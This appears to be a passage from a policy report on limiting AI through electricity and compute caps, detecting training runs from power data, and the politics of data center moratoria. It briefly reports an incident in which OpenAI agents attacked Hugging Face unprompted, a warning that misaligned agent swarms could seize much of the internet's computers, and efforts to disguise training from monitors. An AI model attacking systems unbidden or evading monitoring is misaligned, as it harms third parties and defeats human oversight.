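The hard part is choosing a limit that the United States and China would both accept. A freeze on current capacity would prevent the most construction in the United States, where the biggest technology companies planned to spend about $670 billion on computing in 2026. China would lose less construction, but it would have to stay at about a fifth of America's compute and give up the benefit of its abundant electricity. Chinese leaders who expect to solve their chip shortage in the 2030s would have good reason to refuse.

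An equal ceiling on electricity would affect countries very unequally. Suppose a treaty let each country use 10 GW of IT power for AI. With hardware like that at Colossus 2, the United States could run nearly 12 million H100 equivalents, while China could run fewer than 5 million with hardware like Horinger's. But for the first several years, the ceiling would restrict only the United States, which might have to switch off existing data centers to comply, because China would need that time to make enough chips to reach it.

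A limit on the compute each country may add avoids some of these problems. If both countries could add the same percentage each year, America would keep its fivefold advantage. If both could add a million H100 equivalents a year, starting from 15 million for America and 3 million for the other, America's advantage would fall to 2.5-fold after five years. Negotiators could settle on a limit between these two, provided each side could check what the other was running.

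The Gulf states would have to give up one of their main plans for making their economies less dependent on oil, and would probably want something in return. Taiwan and South Korea would lose chip sales. The United States has more influence over these partners than over China, but it would be asking them to give up income for a slowdown that American companies might still be lobbying to end.

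## Whether electricity can be used to find and single out frontier training

To enforce a limit set by national law or treaty, officials have to find the data centers it covers and work out which ones are doing frontier research. Tracking electricity helps a great deal with finding large sites, but much less with determining what the chips inside are doing, and it cannot show how capable the resulting model is.

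### Why chips are easier to regulate than electricity

The standard case for regulating AI through its hardware comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models, but computing hardware is physical. Sastry and colleagues argued that compute is a good target for regulation because it is detectable, excludable (a government can keep someone from getting it) and quantifiable, and because only a few companies make it. They thought governments could use these properties to see who is building advanced AI, influence who gets compute, and enforce rules. They listed changing the overall pace of AI as a possible use, but disagreed among themselves about which uses would be desirable.

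They argue that compute is detectable partly because large-scale AI needs thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of power. Electricity itself, as a target of regulation, has the four properties to very different degrees.

| Property | AI chips | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Easy to ship unnoticed, hard to hide once thousands run together | Obvious at a large site, ordinary at a site of 20 MW |
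| Excludable | A manufacturer can refuse a buyer | A utility can refuse a customer, who may have a private power plant |
| Quantifiable | Officials can count chips and look up their speed | Meters measure it very accurately, but compute per megawatt varies |
| Few suppliers | A few companies dominate design and manufacturing | Thousands of utilities, plus makers of turbines, engines, solar panels and batteries |

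Electricity is harder to control than AI chips mainly because it has far more suppliers. A government needs the cooperation of a few companies to control chips, but to control electricity it has to work through thousands of utilities and watch for private power plants. Electricity also has far more uses. Customers buy AI chips to run AI, but a megawatt can just as well supply a steel mill or a streaming service.

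Even a precise measurement of a site's electricity use gives only a rough estimate of its compute. A megawatt at Colossus 2 supports about two and a half times as much compute as one at Huawei's Horinger campus. To limit compute with a cap in megawatts, a regulator would have to know which chips each site uses and lower the cap as chips improve.

Sastry and colleagues recommended excluding small-scale AI and non-AI computing from any controls, partly to protect privacy. A minimum size in megawatts would exempt small AI sites, but to exempt a bank's large data center, officials would also need to know what the building was for.

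### Finding a data center from above

Researchers outside government have already shown that they can learn a lot from power equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group finds and measures AI data centers. The group starts with news, company announcements, permits and social media, then looks for the site in satellite images. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognized the buildings there from their resemblance to an Amazon data center in Indiana.

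Three features distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Rows of cooling units with large fans stand beside the building or on its roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in a line along its edge. A substation connects it to the grid, and even sites with their own power plants almost always get one eventually.

The cooling equipment also shows roughly how much power the chips can use, because nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how cooling capacity depends on the type of unit, its floor area, and the number and width of its fans. It then calculates:

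IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. At one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Their model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW of cooling.

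The method depends on identifying the equipment correctly. Researchers at first mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and so estimated 1.5 GW for a building much too small to use that much power. Other documents help catch such errors. For example, the air permits required for diesel generators typically state how many there are and how much power each can supply. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

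About 80% of these estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, so an estimate of 100 MW usually means the site's actual power is between 71 and 140 MW. That is accurate enough to find the world's largest sites, but an agency enforcing a legal limit of 100 MW would need meter readings for any site whose estimate fell in that range.

In late November 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 96 sites with 15.1 GW of IT power, or 19.6 GW including cooling and other overhead. On 3 December, Epoch AI estimated that the database included 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%. It calculated this share by comparing the sites it had found with worldwide chip sales, because satellite images alone could not show how much was missing.

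Much of the missing compute is probably in data centers below about 100 MW, which attract less news coverage and are harder to spot. A site with 100 MW of IT power could still complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 16 days using GB200 racks. Some larger buildings are also hard to measure. Amazon's standard design, for example, can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside.

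Even a well-documented site may have an unknown user. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates the site's IT power at 237 MW but lists Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, only as a "speculative" user. Cloud companies often keep their rental contracts secret, and one site can run many jobs for several customers.

A government could track data centers better than Epoch AI because it can demand records. A utility knows every customer that draws 20 MW, and an air agency knows who has applied to run gas turbines. Satellite images would be more useful for checking another country's declarations. The research firm SemiAnalysis also uses them to track data centers, but it sells its results to companies instead of publishing them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

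### What a power meter can tell

An ordinary billing meter records a customer's electricity use every 15 minutes or every hour. That is often enough to enforce a cap on a site's total power, but too slow to identify training by its distinctive pattern of power use, which repeats about once a second.

Training makes a data center's power use rise and fall rhythmically because, in each step, thousands of chips calculate at high power, then draw less while they exchange results. Chips that serve customers handle requests that start and finish at irregular times, so their combined power fluctuates without a steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter on a data center's main supply could pick out the rhythm of training. Its detector follows changes in the rhythm's speed, which occur in real training when some chips overheat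 or fall behind.

In simulated five-minute recordings, the detector identified at least 96% of training runs. It gave false alarms in 1% of recordings in which the data center was mainly serving customers. The meter must take at least two readings a second, which is not technically demanding. Inspectors could clamp it to the supply cable, so they would not have to rely on the operator's equipment.

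A false-alarm rate of 1% is still too high to treat each alarm as a violation. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so an innocent site would set off about three alarms a day. With a full day of recordings, Kimpson and colleagues could lower the rate to 0.1% and still catch most runs, even when the operator used extra compute to try to disguise them. If inspectors applied that test every day to the 96 sites Epoch AI covers, they would have to investigate about one false alarm every ten days.

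These results come entirely from simulations, and other equipment with a similar power cycle can also set off the detector. The simulated data centers devoted 90% of their AI power to one main job. A frontier developer uses much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, and a site running hundreds of small experiments would have many overlapping power cycles. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a meter can detect one large run than that it can measure research.

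Researchers have also taken measurements on real hardware, but at a much smaller scale. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports 930 five-second recordings from a probe clamped around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. During the recordings, the chip trained one of 17 AI models, used one to produce answers (inference), or did one of 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier told these three categories apart with 97% accuracy, including for models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was the update to the model's parameters at the end of each step.

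The probe took 10 million readings a second, but Gargiulo and Kulp found that the classifier worked almost as well with far fewer. It still needed a sensor at the chip, and a training run of 10²⁶ operations uses about 7,700 recent chips, so inspectors would probably have to check a sample. Nobody yet knows whether a classifier developed on one H200 would work on Google's or Amazon's chips.

Chips also have built-in sensors that report power, temperature and activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used these readings to identify training among 152 AI and non-AI jobs. The method needs no new equipment, and Kimpson and colleagues give its accuracy as 98.2%. But the operator controls the software that reports the readings, so inspectors would need a way to confirm them.

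None of these methods can single out frontier training. A company training a modest translation model would produce the same kind of rhythm as one training the next Claude. Reinforcement learning would probably also be hard to recognize, because it uses chips in much the same way as serving customers does. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded three kinds of training, but not reinforcement learning. Rationing electricity by use would therefore require access to a company's records as well as its power supply.

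### Many sites but few owners

A developer can train one model across several distant data centers, but Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who both worked on the 2024 paper on compute, think the worry that this makes frontier training harder to find is overstated. They told the news site Transformer that only about a dozen companies own enough data centers to train a frontier model, even if they spread the work over many sites (Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, 2025).

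With so few owners, a government could follow each company's chip purchases instead of searching for every building. Cloud companies also know which customers rent large amounts of compute, and if they shared this through a government program, officials could notice a customer who split a large training run among several providers. The fiber network is another clue, because linking distant sites for this kind of training takes major construction.

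This argument is strong for the first stage of training, in which the sites exchange huge amounts of data. It is weaker for reinforcement learning, which needs much less communication and could use smaller sites with ordinary connections. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that this newer kind of training was less well understood. Tracking ownership would still help, since the company has to get its chips from somewhere. But the argument supports tracking companies and chips, with electricity in only a secondary role.

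### What inspectors would check under a treaty

Proposals for an international halt also rely mainly on chips. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. Countries could build it before they agree that a halt is necessary. The halt would last until researchers could justify resuming, which might take decades. In their research agenda, Barnett and Scher ask how controls on specialized chips could enforce such a long moratorium, and how much compute governments would have to monitor once it began.

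Sastry and colleagues suggested an international registry of AI chips. Electricity could help inspectors check it. Each country would declare its data centers and the chips in them, and inspectors would compare the declared sites with satellite images, permits and utility records. They would then estimate how many chips each site could power:

number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of other equipment

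A GB200 rack holds 72 chips and needs about 150 kW, including other computing equipment. A site with an estimated 100 MW of IT power could therefore run about 48,000 chips. If the estimate came from satellite images, the usual error would put the number between 34,000 and 67,000. Inspectors would have no reason to question a declaration of 40,000 chips, but a declaration of 20,000 would justify a visit. They might find empty rooms or older chips.

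Energy records would be more conclusive for sites that had used very little electricity. Even if every chip ran at top speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations on GB200 racks at 8-bit precision would take about 15,000 megawatt-hours, including cooling. A site with such hardware that had used less than that could not have completed the run. But a 20 MW site uses that much in about a month, so this test would clear only small or mostly idle sites.

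Inspectors would need other evidence to find out what the chips were doing. Kimpson and colleagues list activity logs stored on the chips, devices that monitor data passing between chips, interviews with staff, and whistleblower programs. All of these depend on the operator's hardware or employees. The main attraction of an outside power meter for countries that distrust each other is that it depends on neither.

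A treaty could set its threshold for inspections by site power, by number of chips, or by both. A power threshold is easier to check from a distance. If it were as low as 20 MW, though, it would cover many data centers used for banking or streaming, and inspectors would have to go inside to tell them apart from AI sites. A chip threshold would exclude those data centers, but inspectors could miss an undeclared AI site. Using power to decide where to inspect and chip counts to decide what is allowed would reduce both problems.

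### How power limits compare with more direct ones

A government that wants to slow frontier AI can also restrict chips, training runs, model quality or research. These measures more directly target what worries supporters of a slowdown, but most of them require more information from companies.

| Limit | What it restricts | How officials would check it | Where it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power limit | Electricity for a site, company or country | Meters, permits and satellite images | More efficient chips, and companies' freedom to choose what to cut |
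| Chip controls | Who can buy advanced chips, and how many | Sales records and inspections | Smuggling, rented chips and chips already sold |
| Training-compute threshold | Training runs above a set number of operations | Company reports and audits | Better methods, and compute that the rules do not count |
| Pretraining-loss limit | Models that predict text better than a set level | A shared test | Improvements after the first stage of training |
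| Cap on research compute | Compute used to make AI more capable | Audited records of each job | Unclear categories, and growth in total compute |

Chip controls are the closest alternative to a power limit. They would still work if a developer bought gas turbines or divided its work among small sites, because each site needs chips. But they do little about chips that companies already own, whereas a power cut takes effect immediately. American chip controls also mainly restrict foreign buyers, so the United States would have to ration chips at home to slow its own companies this way.

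### Training-compute thresholds

A compute threshold can cover large training runs without covering the rest of a data center's work. Epoch AI points out that companies decide roughly how much compute to use before a run begins, that auditors can check the amount afterwards, and that the figures are comparable between companies. These are advantages over measuring electricity use, which includes research and everything else a data center does.

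But the number of operations used in training has become a worse guide to a model's capability. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining, the first stage of training, accounted for 90 to 99% of a model's training compute. Later stages now matter much more. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, the model it was probably based on. The additional training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining.

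Rules also differ on which compute to count. A developer can use a large model to write training material for a smaller one, or train the smaller model to imitate it. The EU's rules count the compute used to generate such material, but President Biden's now-defunct executive order did not. A power limit avoids these disputes because the meter measures all the electricity, whatever the developer uses it for. Neither kind of limit would account for a better method that produced a stronger model with the same compute.

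### Limits on pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published OpenAI's own results in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and argued for using perplexity, a measure that does reflect better methods, to compare developers and set shared safety standards. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before, so a lower loss means a better model. Researchers often express the same quantity as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

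Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits" and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as expecting further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, that means a perplexity of about two.

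OpenAI's models have been approaching that level quickly. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), their log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then. At the recent rate, models would cross Pachocki's whole range in about seven weeks, compared with 11 months at the earlier rate. A power limit would not have revealed the change, since a site can train a much better model without drawing more electricity.

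Anthropic's Jared Kaplan welcomed the idea but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. First, it ignores reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149 on Anthropic's index of general capability, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Second, companies could make their loss look worse without weakening the model. Third, developers might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic has thousands of automated training environments for it, and some evidence suggests that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

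OpenAI's figures support the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit based on loss alone would have reflected almost none of the progress in between. Kaplan suggests also tracking the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

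Perplexity is also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict and lowers perplexity. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a neutral third party could fairly easily build a shared test. They support limiting perplexity as part of a larger set of rules, but are more concerned that current models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to turn them into superhuman AI researchers.

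An auditor with access to a model's loss could apply a limit before the model is released, which isn't possible with measures that apply only to released products. Anthropic's published loss curve, for example, includes three models from August, September and November 2026 that it had not released, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Electricity records are also available early, but they don't measure the model's quality.

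### Caps on research compute

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose restricting capabilities research directly. Each company would log every job its chips run and classify it as capabilities research or something else, such as serving customers or safety research. The company would publish the totals regularly, and an independent auditor would check them. Companies would then limit capabilities research to a fixed share of their compute.

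Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by one year. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems speed up their own improvement so much that progress becomes extremely fast. Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal. They also expect a year to be too short to prevent disaster by itself, and want governments to use it to set up a more durable agreement.

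The proposal would be far more selective than a power limit. In its example, a company without a cap uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% for customers. Reducing the research share to 15% would cut capabilities research by 77%, and the company could use the freed chips for customers and safety work. A power limit that cut every use equally would have to take away 77% of the company's electricity to reduce research as much, and customers would lose 77% of their service.

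Deciding what counts as capabilities research is hard because much safety work also makes models more useful. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes counting doubtful cases as capabilities research and ignoring work that needs little computing. This would make the cap stricter but could discourage some safety research. In a longer version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that companies describe a random sample of about 30 projects they classify as something other than capabilities research. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could keep errors to about 6%, but no company has tested this yet.

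Power readings could help auditors check that the company had logged all its chips. If a site used much more electricity than the logged jobs could explain, auditors would know that some work was missing from the logs. Small gaps would be harder to interpret, because AI data centers typically average only 60 to 80% of their maximum power.

The estimated delay of a year depends on how heavily research relies on compute. If methods keep improving at the usual rate, as the delay model used earlier assumes, cutting compute by 77% delays progress by only 6 to 7.5 months. A longer delay is plausible if researchers also find fewer new methods because they have less compute.

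Because the cap is a share of total compute, it also becomes less restrictive as a company grows. If total compute rose 3.3-fold a year, 15% of that total would equal the company's original research compute after about 15 months. If a power limit also froze the company's electricity use, and compute grew only because chips became 40% more efficient each year, this would take more than four years.

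## Costs, alliances and political effects

Rules on chips, research compute or model quality would target frontier AI more directly than a power limit, but no mass movement supports them. Data centers already have many opponents, who can act now through zoning and utility law. People who want to slow frontier AI therefore have to decide whether to join a popular campaign with other aims or wait for a better-designed measure.

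### What voters support

Forty of the 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026 went against data centers, according to the breakdown in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026).

| Result | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved: full bans on data centers | 5 |
| Approved: partial bans, such as bans on large sites only | 12 |
| Approved: six-month pauses | 3 |
| Approved: other binding rules on zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 |
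| Approved: non-binding statements of opposition | 2 |
| Rejected: non-binding statements of support | 7 |
| Rejected: land-use changes that would have allowed data centers | 5 |
| Rejected: terms for a village's talks with a developer | 1 |
| Rejected: a review requirement for some developments, the one result that favored developers | 1 |

The measures came from only ten states, and 21 of the 41 were in Ohio. Nine of the 40 results against data centers were non-binding, and none of the measures regulates AI models.

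Early accounts of the vote stressed local complaints. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, reported concerns about energy bills, land use and the economic impact of AI. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, described anger over utility costs and pollution, and a years-long fight by Black environmental organizers.

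David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who founded a nonprofit that educates the public about AI risk, thinks voters want a pause on AI itself. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026), Krueger points to two races for governor. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa campaigned on an immediate data center moratorium and defeated the incumbent, Greg Abbott. In New Hampshire, Kelly Ayotte, a vulnerable incumbent, took up the call for a moratorium and won.

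The Texas result is weak evidence, because Democrats gained seats almost everywhere that day, a net 262 in state legislatures by Bonatesta's early count. Ayotte's win is somewhat stronger evidence, because she won as a Republican while her party lost both chambers of the state legislature. But it suggests only that a moratorium on data centers is popular, and many things can decide a single race.

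Polls find wide support for slowing AI. About two in three Americans see at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to a Politico poll cited by Giella (2026) in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. Schrager (2026), in *Expect more data center moratoriums*, mentions a survey in which 80% wanted more obstacles to slow AI. But when the news outlet Heatmap asked opponents of data centers to explain their opposition in their own words, very few gave reasons related to AI safety, as the writer Andy Masley points out.

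These findings are compatible. When a pollster raises the subject, many people agree that AI should slow down, but other concerns led them to oppose data centers. An alliance with them would bring a lot of votes, but it could end if companies addressed those concerns.

### The dispute over electricity bills

Higher bills are probably the easiest of those concerns for companies to address. *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, says data centers "will drive up electricity costs". *Four Reasons New AI Data Centers Won’t Overwhelm the Electricity Grid*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, disputes this. It calculates that average US electricity prices are 6% lower than in 2010 after inflation, and attributes recent increases mainly to natural gas prices, along with the cost of replacing old lines and repairing storm damage. It also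 argues that special contracts can make data centers pay for the equipment they need.

A national average can hide large local differences. Where a grid is short of capacity at peak hours, as PJM was in 2025, new demand raises the price every customer pays for capacity. Where a grid has spare capacity, a large new customer can lower other people's bills by helping to pay for existing power lines. According to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026), researchers struggle to tell which effect is larger in a given place because companies keep much of the data private.

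The campaign against data centers could lose some support if companies or Congress protected households from higher electricity bills. The Ratepayer Protection Act has already advanced in the House of Representatives.

### The case for an alliance

People who fear advanced AI have had trouble attracting a large following of their own. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that protests with carefully hedged demands, such as asking chief executives to commit to a pause if everyone else does, can attract only a limited number of people.

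A commenter on Nat Purser's essay in Asterisk compared a possible alliance to the campaign for more housing, which brings together free-market advocates, developers, young renters and some socialists. The commenter thought Sanders's moratorium bill could introduce people worried about jobs or the environment to the idea of AI risk, and that they might listen because the bill takes their own concerns seriously.

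The LessWrong post *Why not take the AI fight to the ground* suggests adding AI safety clauses to local measures. For example, a county that bans data centers could also forbid AI companies to release untested models there. The county might lose in court, but the author mainly wants people to start asking what an untested model is. A commenter replied that residents benefit from a local ban even if the data center moves elsewhere, but that someone worried about AI gains nothing from the move and could be worse off if the new site is beyond the reach of local laws.

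A freeze would also give lawmakers bargaining power. Companies can now keep building if Congress doesn't pass a safety law, but under the U.S. Senate bill they could not. Companies would then have a reason to support a safety law, though they could also lobby to repeal the freeze.

The threat of a freeze might be enough to produce concessions. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the White House was taking a risk by relying on such limited regulation, because "plan B is Bernie at the moment". But companies' concessions may have little to do with AI safety. In March, they promised to pay for their own power, which addressed concerns about electricity bills. Two days after the November election, OpenAI offered new data center commitments along with recommendations on AI policy (Deutscher, 2026).

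The AI Now Institute wants a national moratorium with a time limit, so that states, local governments and utility regulators can write rules before construction resumes. A fixed end date would make a moratorium easier to accept, but it would weaken lawmakers' bargaining position because companies could wait for it to expire.

### Whether a short delay would help

Joe Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that even limited or temporary restraint could make a significant difference to safety, though he accepts that particular measures might not be worth their trade-offs. One possible benefit is that a better-prepared government would make the most important decisions, a point acknowledged even in a March 2026 LessWrong essay against Sanders's bill.

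The next president takes office in January 2029, so a six-month delay would help only with AI systems that would otherwise arrive after July 2028. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that the danger could come much sooner. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over a large part of the internet's computers.

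It is also unclear whether the next president would be better prepared. *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) found that in August, likely Democratic candidates were avoiding the question of a pause. Some Democratic strategists feared that the party would be caught unprepared. The new Congress could act as early as January 2027, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause on advanced AI at the top of the Democratic agenda.

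Safety researchers could use extra time more productively now than in 2023, when scientists and business leaders first called for a pause. Amodei writes that the models of that period were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Today's models show both what can go wrong and how to build AI well. He thinks an extra year or two of research before AI reaches critical capability could greatly reduce the risk. But under the delay model used earlier, a one-year freeze on electricity or compute would add only about half a year at most, unless it also slowed the search for better methods.

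A longer freeze could achieve much more. In a LessWrong discussion of Sanders's plan, a contributor ran a forecasting model in which compute for training and experiments permanently stops growing. If growth stops at the start of 2027, AI that can fully automate coding arrives in 2039 instead of 2030. If growth stops two years later, that AI arrives in 2031. No current proposal would achieve such a complete and lasting halt, but the result suggests that an early freeze would delay AI much more than a late one.

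*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on the blog Continuations, proposes that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of new data centers can be built. It argues that AI systems need massive amounts of new computing capacity to improve themselves, so even a coarse limit would delay them significantly. A joint limit would also address the objection that China would catch up.

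### The risk of a backlash

The March LessWrong essay takes the dangers of AI seriously but argues that a moratorium could do harm. It predicts that a moratorium would cause only a short delay and that AI companies and their investors would lobby hard for repeal. Its greater concern is that Sanders's bill would lead the public to associate AI safety with left-wing populism and with claims about water and energy that the essay considers doubtful. Opponents could then dismiss every later proposal for AI regulation as more of the same. The essay cites as a precedent the 2024 backlash among technology investors and executives against progressive politics, which still influences AI policy.

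The essay argues that it would be better to talk to lawmakers about bioweapons and loss of control. It calls for a nonpartisan coalition, domestic safety rules, and a treaty against superintelligence that inspectors could verify by monitoring the compute in data centers. It argues that Sanders's bill would ideally make a pause respectable to discuss but not become law.

Purser raised the same danger in Asterisk, though she also thought the bill might prompt Republicans to think harder about governing AI. So far the issue is less partisan locally than in Congress. Besides Ayotte, the Republican representative Nancy Mace has supported a moratorium in her own state, South Carolina, as Brookings noted, while the federal bill has attracted little Republican support. An alliance built around state and local measures would therefore be less likely to be seen as partisan, but those measures also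 slow AI the least.

Some supporters on LessWrong expect the bill's message to matter more than the construction it stops. They argue that if Congress banned new data centers because AI is dangerous, it would probably ban other dangerous work too. The ban could also discourage researchers from entering the field and show other governments that the United States was serious. The message would be much weaker if most people saw the ban as a response to high electricity bills and noise rather than to AI risk.

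Another LessWrong contributor warned that a shortage of compute could backfire if today's language models, which absorb most of the industry's money and talent, can never lead to AI that matches humans at everything. The shortage could then push companies towards a different approach that works better. The contributor still supports obstructing data centers, partly because a ban could discourage every kind of advanced AI research.

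### Little delay and misplaced credit

Masley has spent much of his time correcting false claims about data centers and the environment, but he is also very worried about advanced AI. He thinks the current backlash is neutral or somewhat harmful for safety. He cites computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's estimate that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if developers built none of the blocked sites elsewhere. In the delay model, New York's pause would delay progress by about three days if it removed 3% of a leading developer's growth in compute for a year, which is longer than Narayanan's estimate but still far too little to affect safety.

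Masley writes that frontier training takes place at perhaps a dozen campuses and that, to his knowledge, no local ban has blocked one of them. He expects restrictions on new data centers to make AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users while companies protect their training runs. The public would then have less contact with AI even as the most capable models kept improving.

He also worries that a politician who supports a data center ban can look tougher on AI to voters than one who supports rules for frontier models. Once the ban passes, voters may feel that the government has dealt with AI, and lawmakers may see less need for a second bill.

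Masley makes an exception for a national moratorium with strong export controls, which he thinks could be good policy. A commenter on Asterisk raised the same point against Purser, noting that the Sanders bill restricts chip exports and is "the closest thing to a pause anyone in office is offering". Purser agreed that the bill would slow AI at least marginally if it could pass. But under the bill, other countries could keep buying the chips only if they matched American protections for workers and the environment, as well as for AI safety. She thinks the United States should use its control over chips only for AI safety. The commenter answered that AI safety comes first in the bill's list of conditions.

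An alliance would also include people who think AI risk is a marketing story. Leigh Phillips's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Jacobin, 2026) describes a split on the American left, where some opponents of data centers dismiss warnings about extinction as "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so benefits the companies selling it. Phillips disagrees with them and thinks people should revise their views when the evidence changes. Masley argues that the environmental campaign is part of the problem, because people who believe AI is both wasteful and useless have little reason to consider whether it could become dangerous.

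### Oversight instead of a pause

Other critics want governments to regulate AI or data centers without stopping construction. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* calls a moratorium "a terrible idea" and a strategic blunder for the left. The essay argues that moratoria are motivated by a wish to keep wealth from concentrating in a few hands but would probably concentrate it further. It calls for public deliberation and democratic control over how AI develops. A blogger replied that the essay misreads the class politics of data center fights but agreed that the left needs a broader plan for governing AI.

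Brookings is more open to local pauses if officials use the time to collect data and negotiate with companies. It wants companies to disclose more about their sites, sign agreements with host communities, and protect other customers from higher electricity bills. These measures would help residents but would not slow frontier AI.

Some critics reject the idea of buying time altogether. In *The problem with pausing data centers*, Koopman and Frazier argue that pausing data centers means pausing AI, because AI depends on computing. They say companies make AI safer by releasing it and fixing the problems that appear. As evidence, they point out that developers ignored the 2023 call for a pause and no catastrophe followed.

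That argument weakened later in 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. The damage was minimal, so the incident fits the view that developers learn from experience. But this works only while mistakes are small enough to recover from, and Amodei believes that more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe.

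Krueger supports a pause but thinks a moratorium on new data centers is not enough. He and 26 other researchers propose that manufacturers stop making chips that can train AI and replace them with chips that can only run approved models. They estimate that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing AI chips. This system would distinguish training from everyday use, which an electricity meter cannot do, but it would require new chips and international agreement.

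Sanders has also moved beyond data centers to AI itself. In September he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI research until the country has strict safety rules. His Senate speech after the election, reported by Giella, is an example of the alliance strategy. In it, he called the votes against data centers "an unmistakable message" and used them to argue for the policy in the bill.

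### Who would bear the costs

A national freeze would disadvantage everyone who uses AI. An industry group, the Data Center Coalition, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a moratorium "risks rationing access to digital services". Existing services could continue, but they would have less room to grow. If the world's AI compute stayed level for a year instead of growing 2.6-fold, users and researchers would end the year with about 62% less compute than otherwise. If AI's electricity supply stayed level but owners replaced all their chips with ones 40% more efficient, the shortfall would be about 46%. Prices would probably rise, and any medical or scientific advances that depend on AI would come later.

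Investment would fall too. Investors are putting some $7 trillion into AI infrastructure, 40% of it in the United States, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Wants To Pause New Data Centers* (2025). Many analysts think the American share, about $2.8 trillion, is supporting the economy. A freeze would delay some of this spending and cancel some, so the loss would be smaller than the full sum. Reason also notes that some skeptics consider the boom a bubble. If they are right, a freeze might prevent some wasteful building.

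A county that imposes a local ban gives up tax revenue and construction jobs, and AI development hardly slows if the project moves to another county. For this reason, Schrager calls the control that states gain over AI "largely an illusion". The ban may still be worth it for residents who mainly want to avoid noise or pollution.

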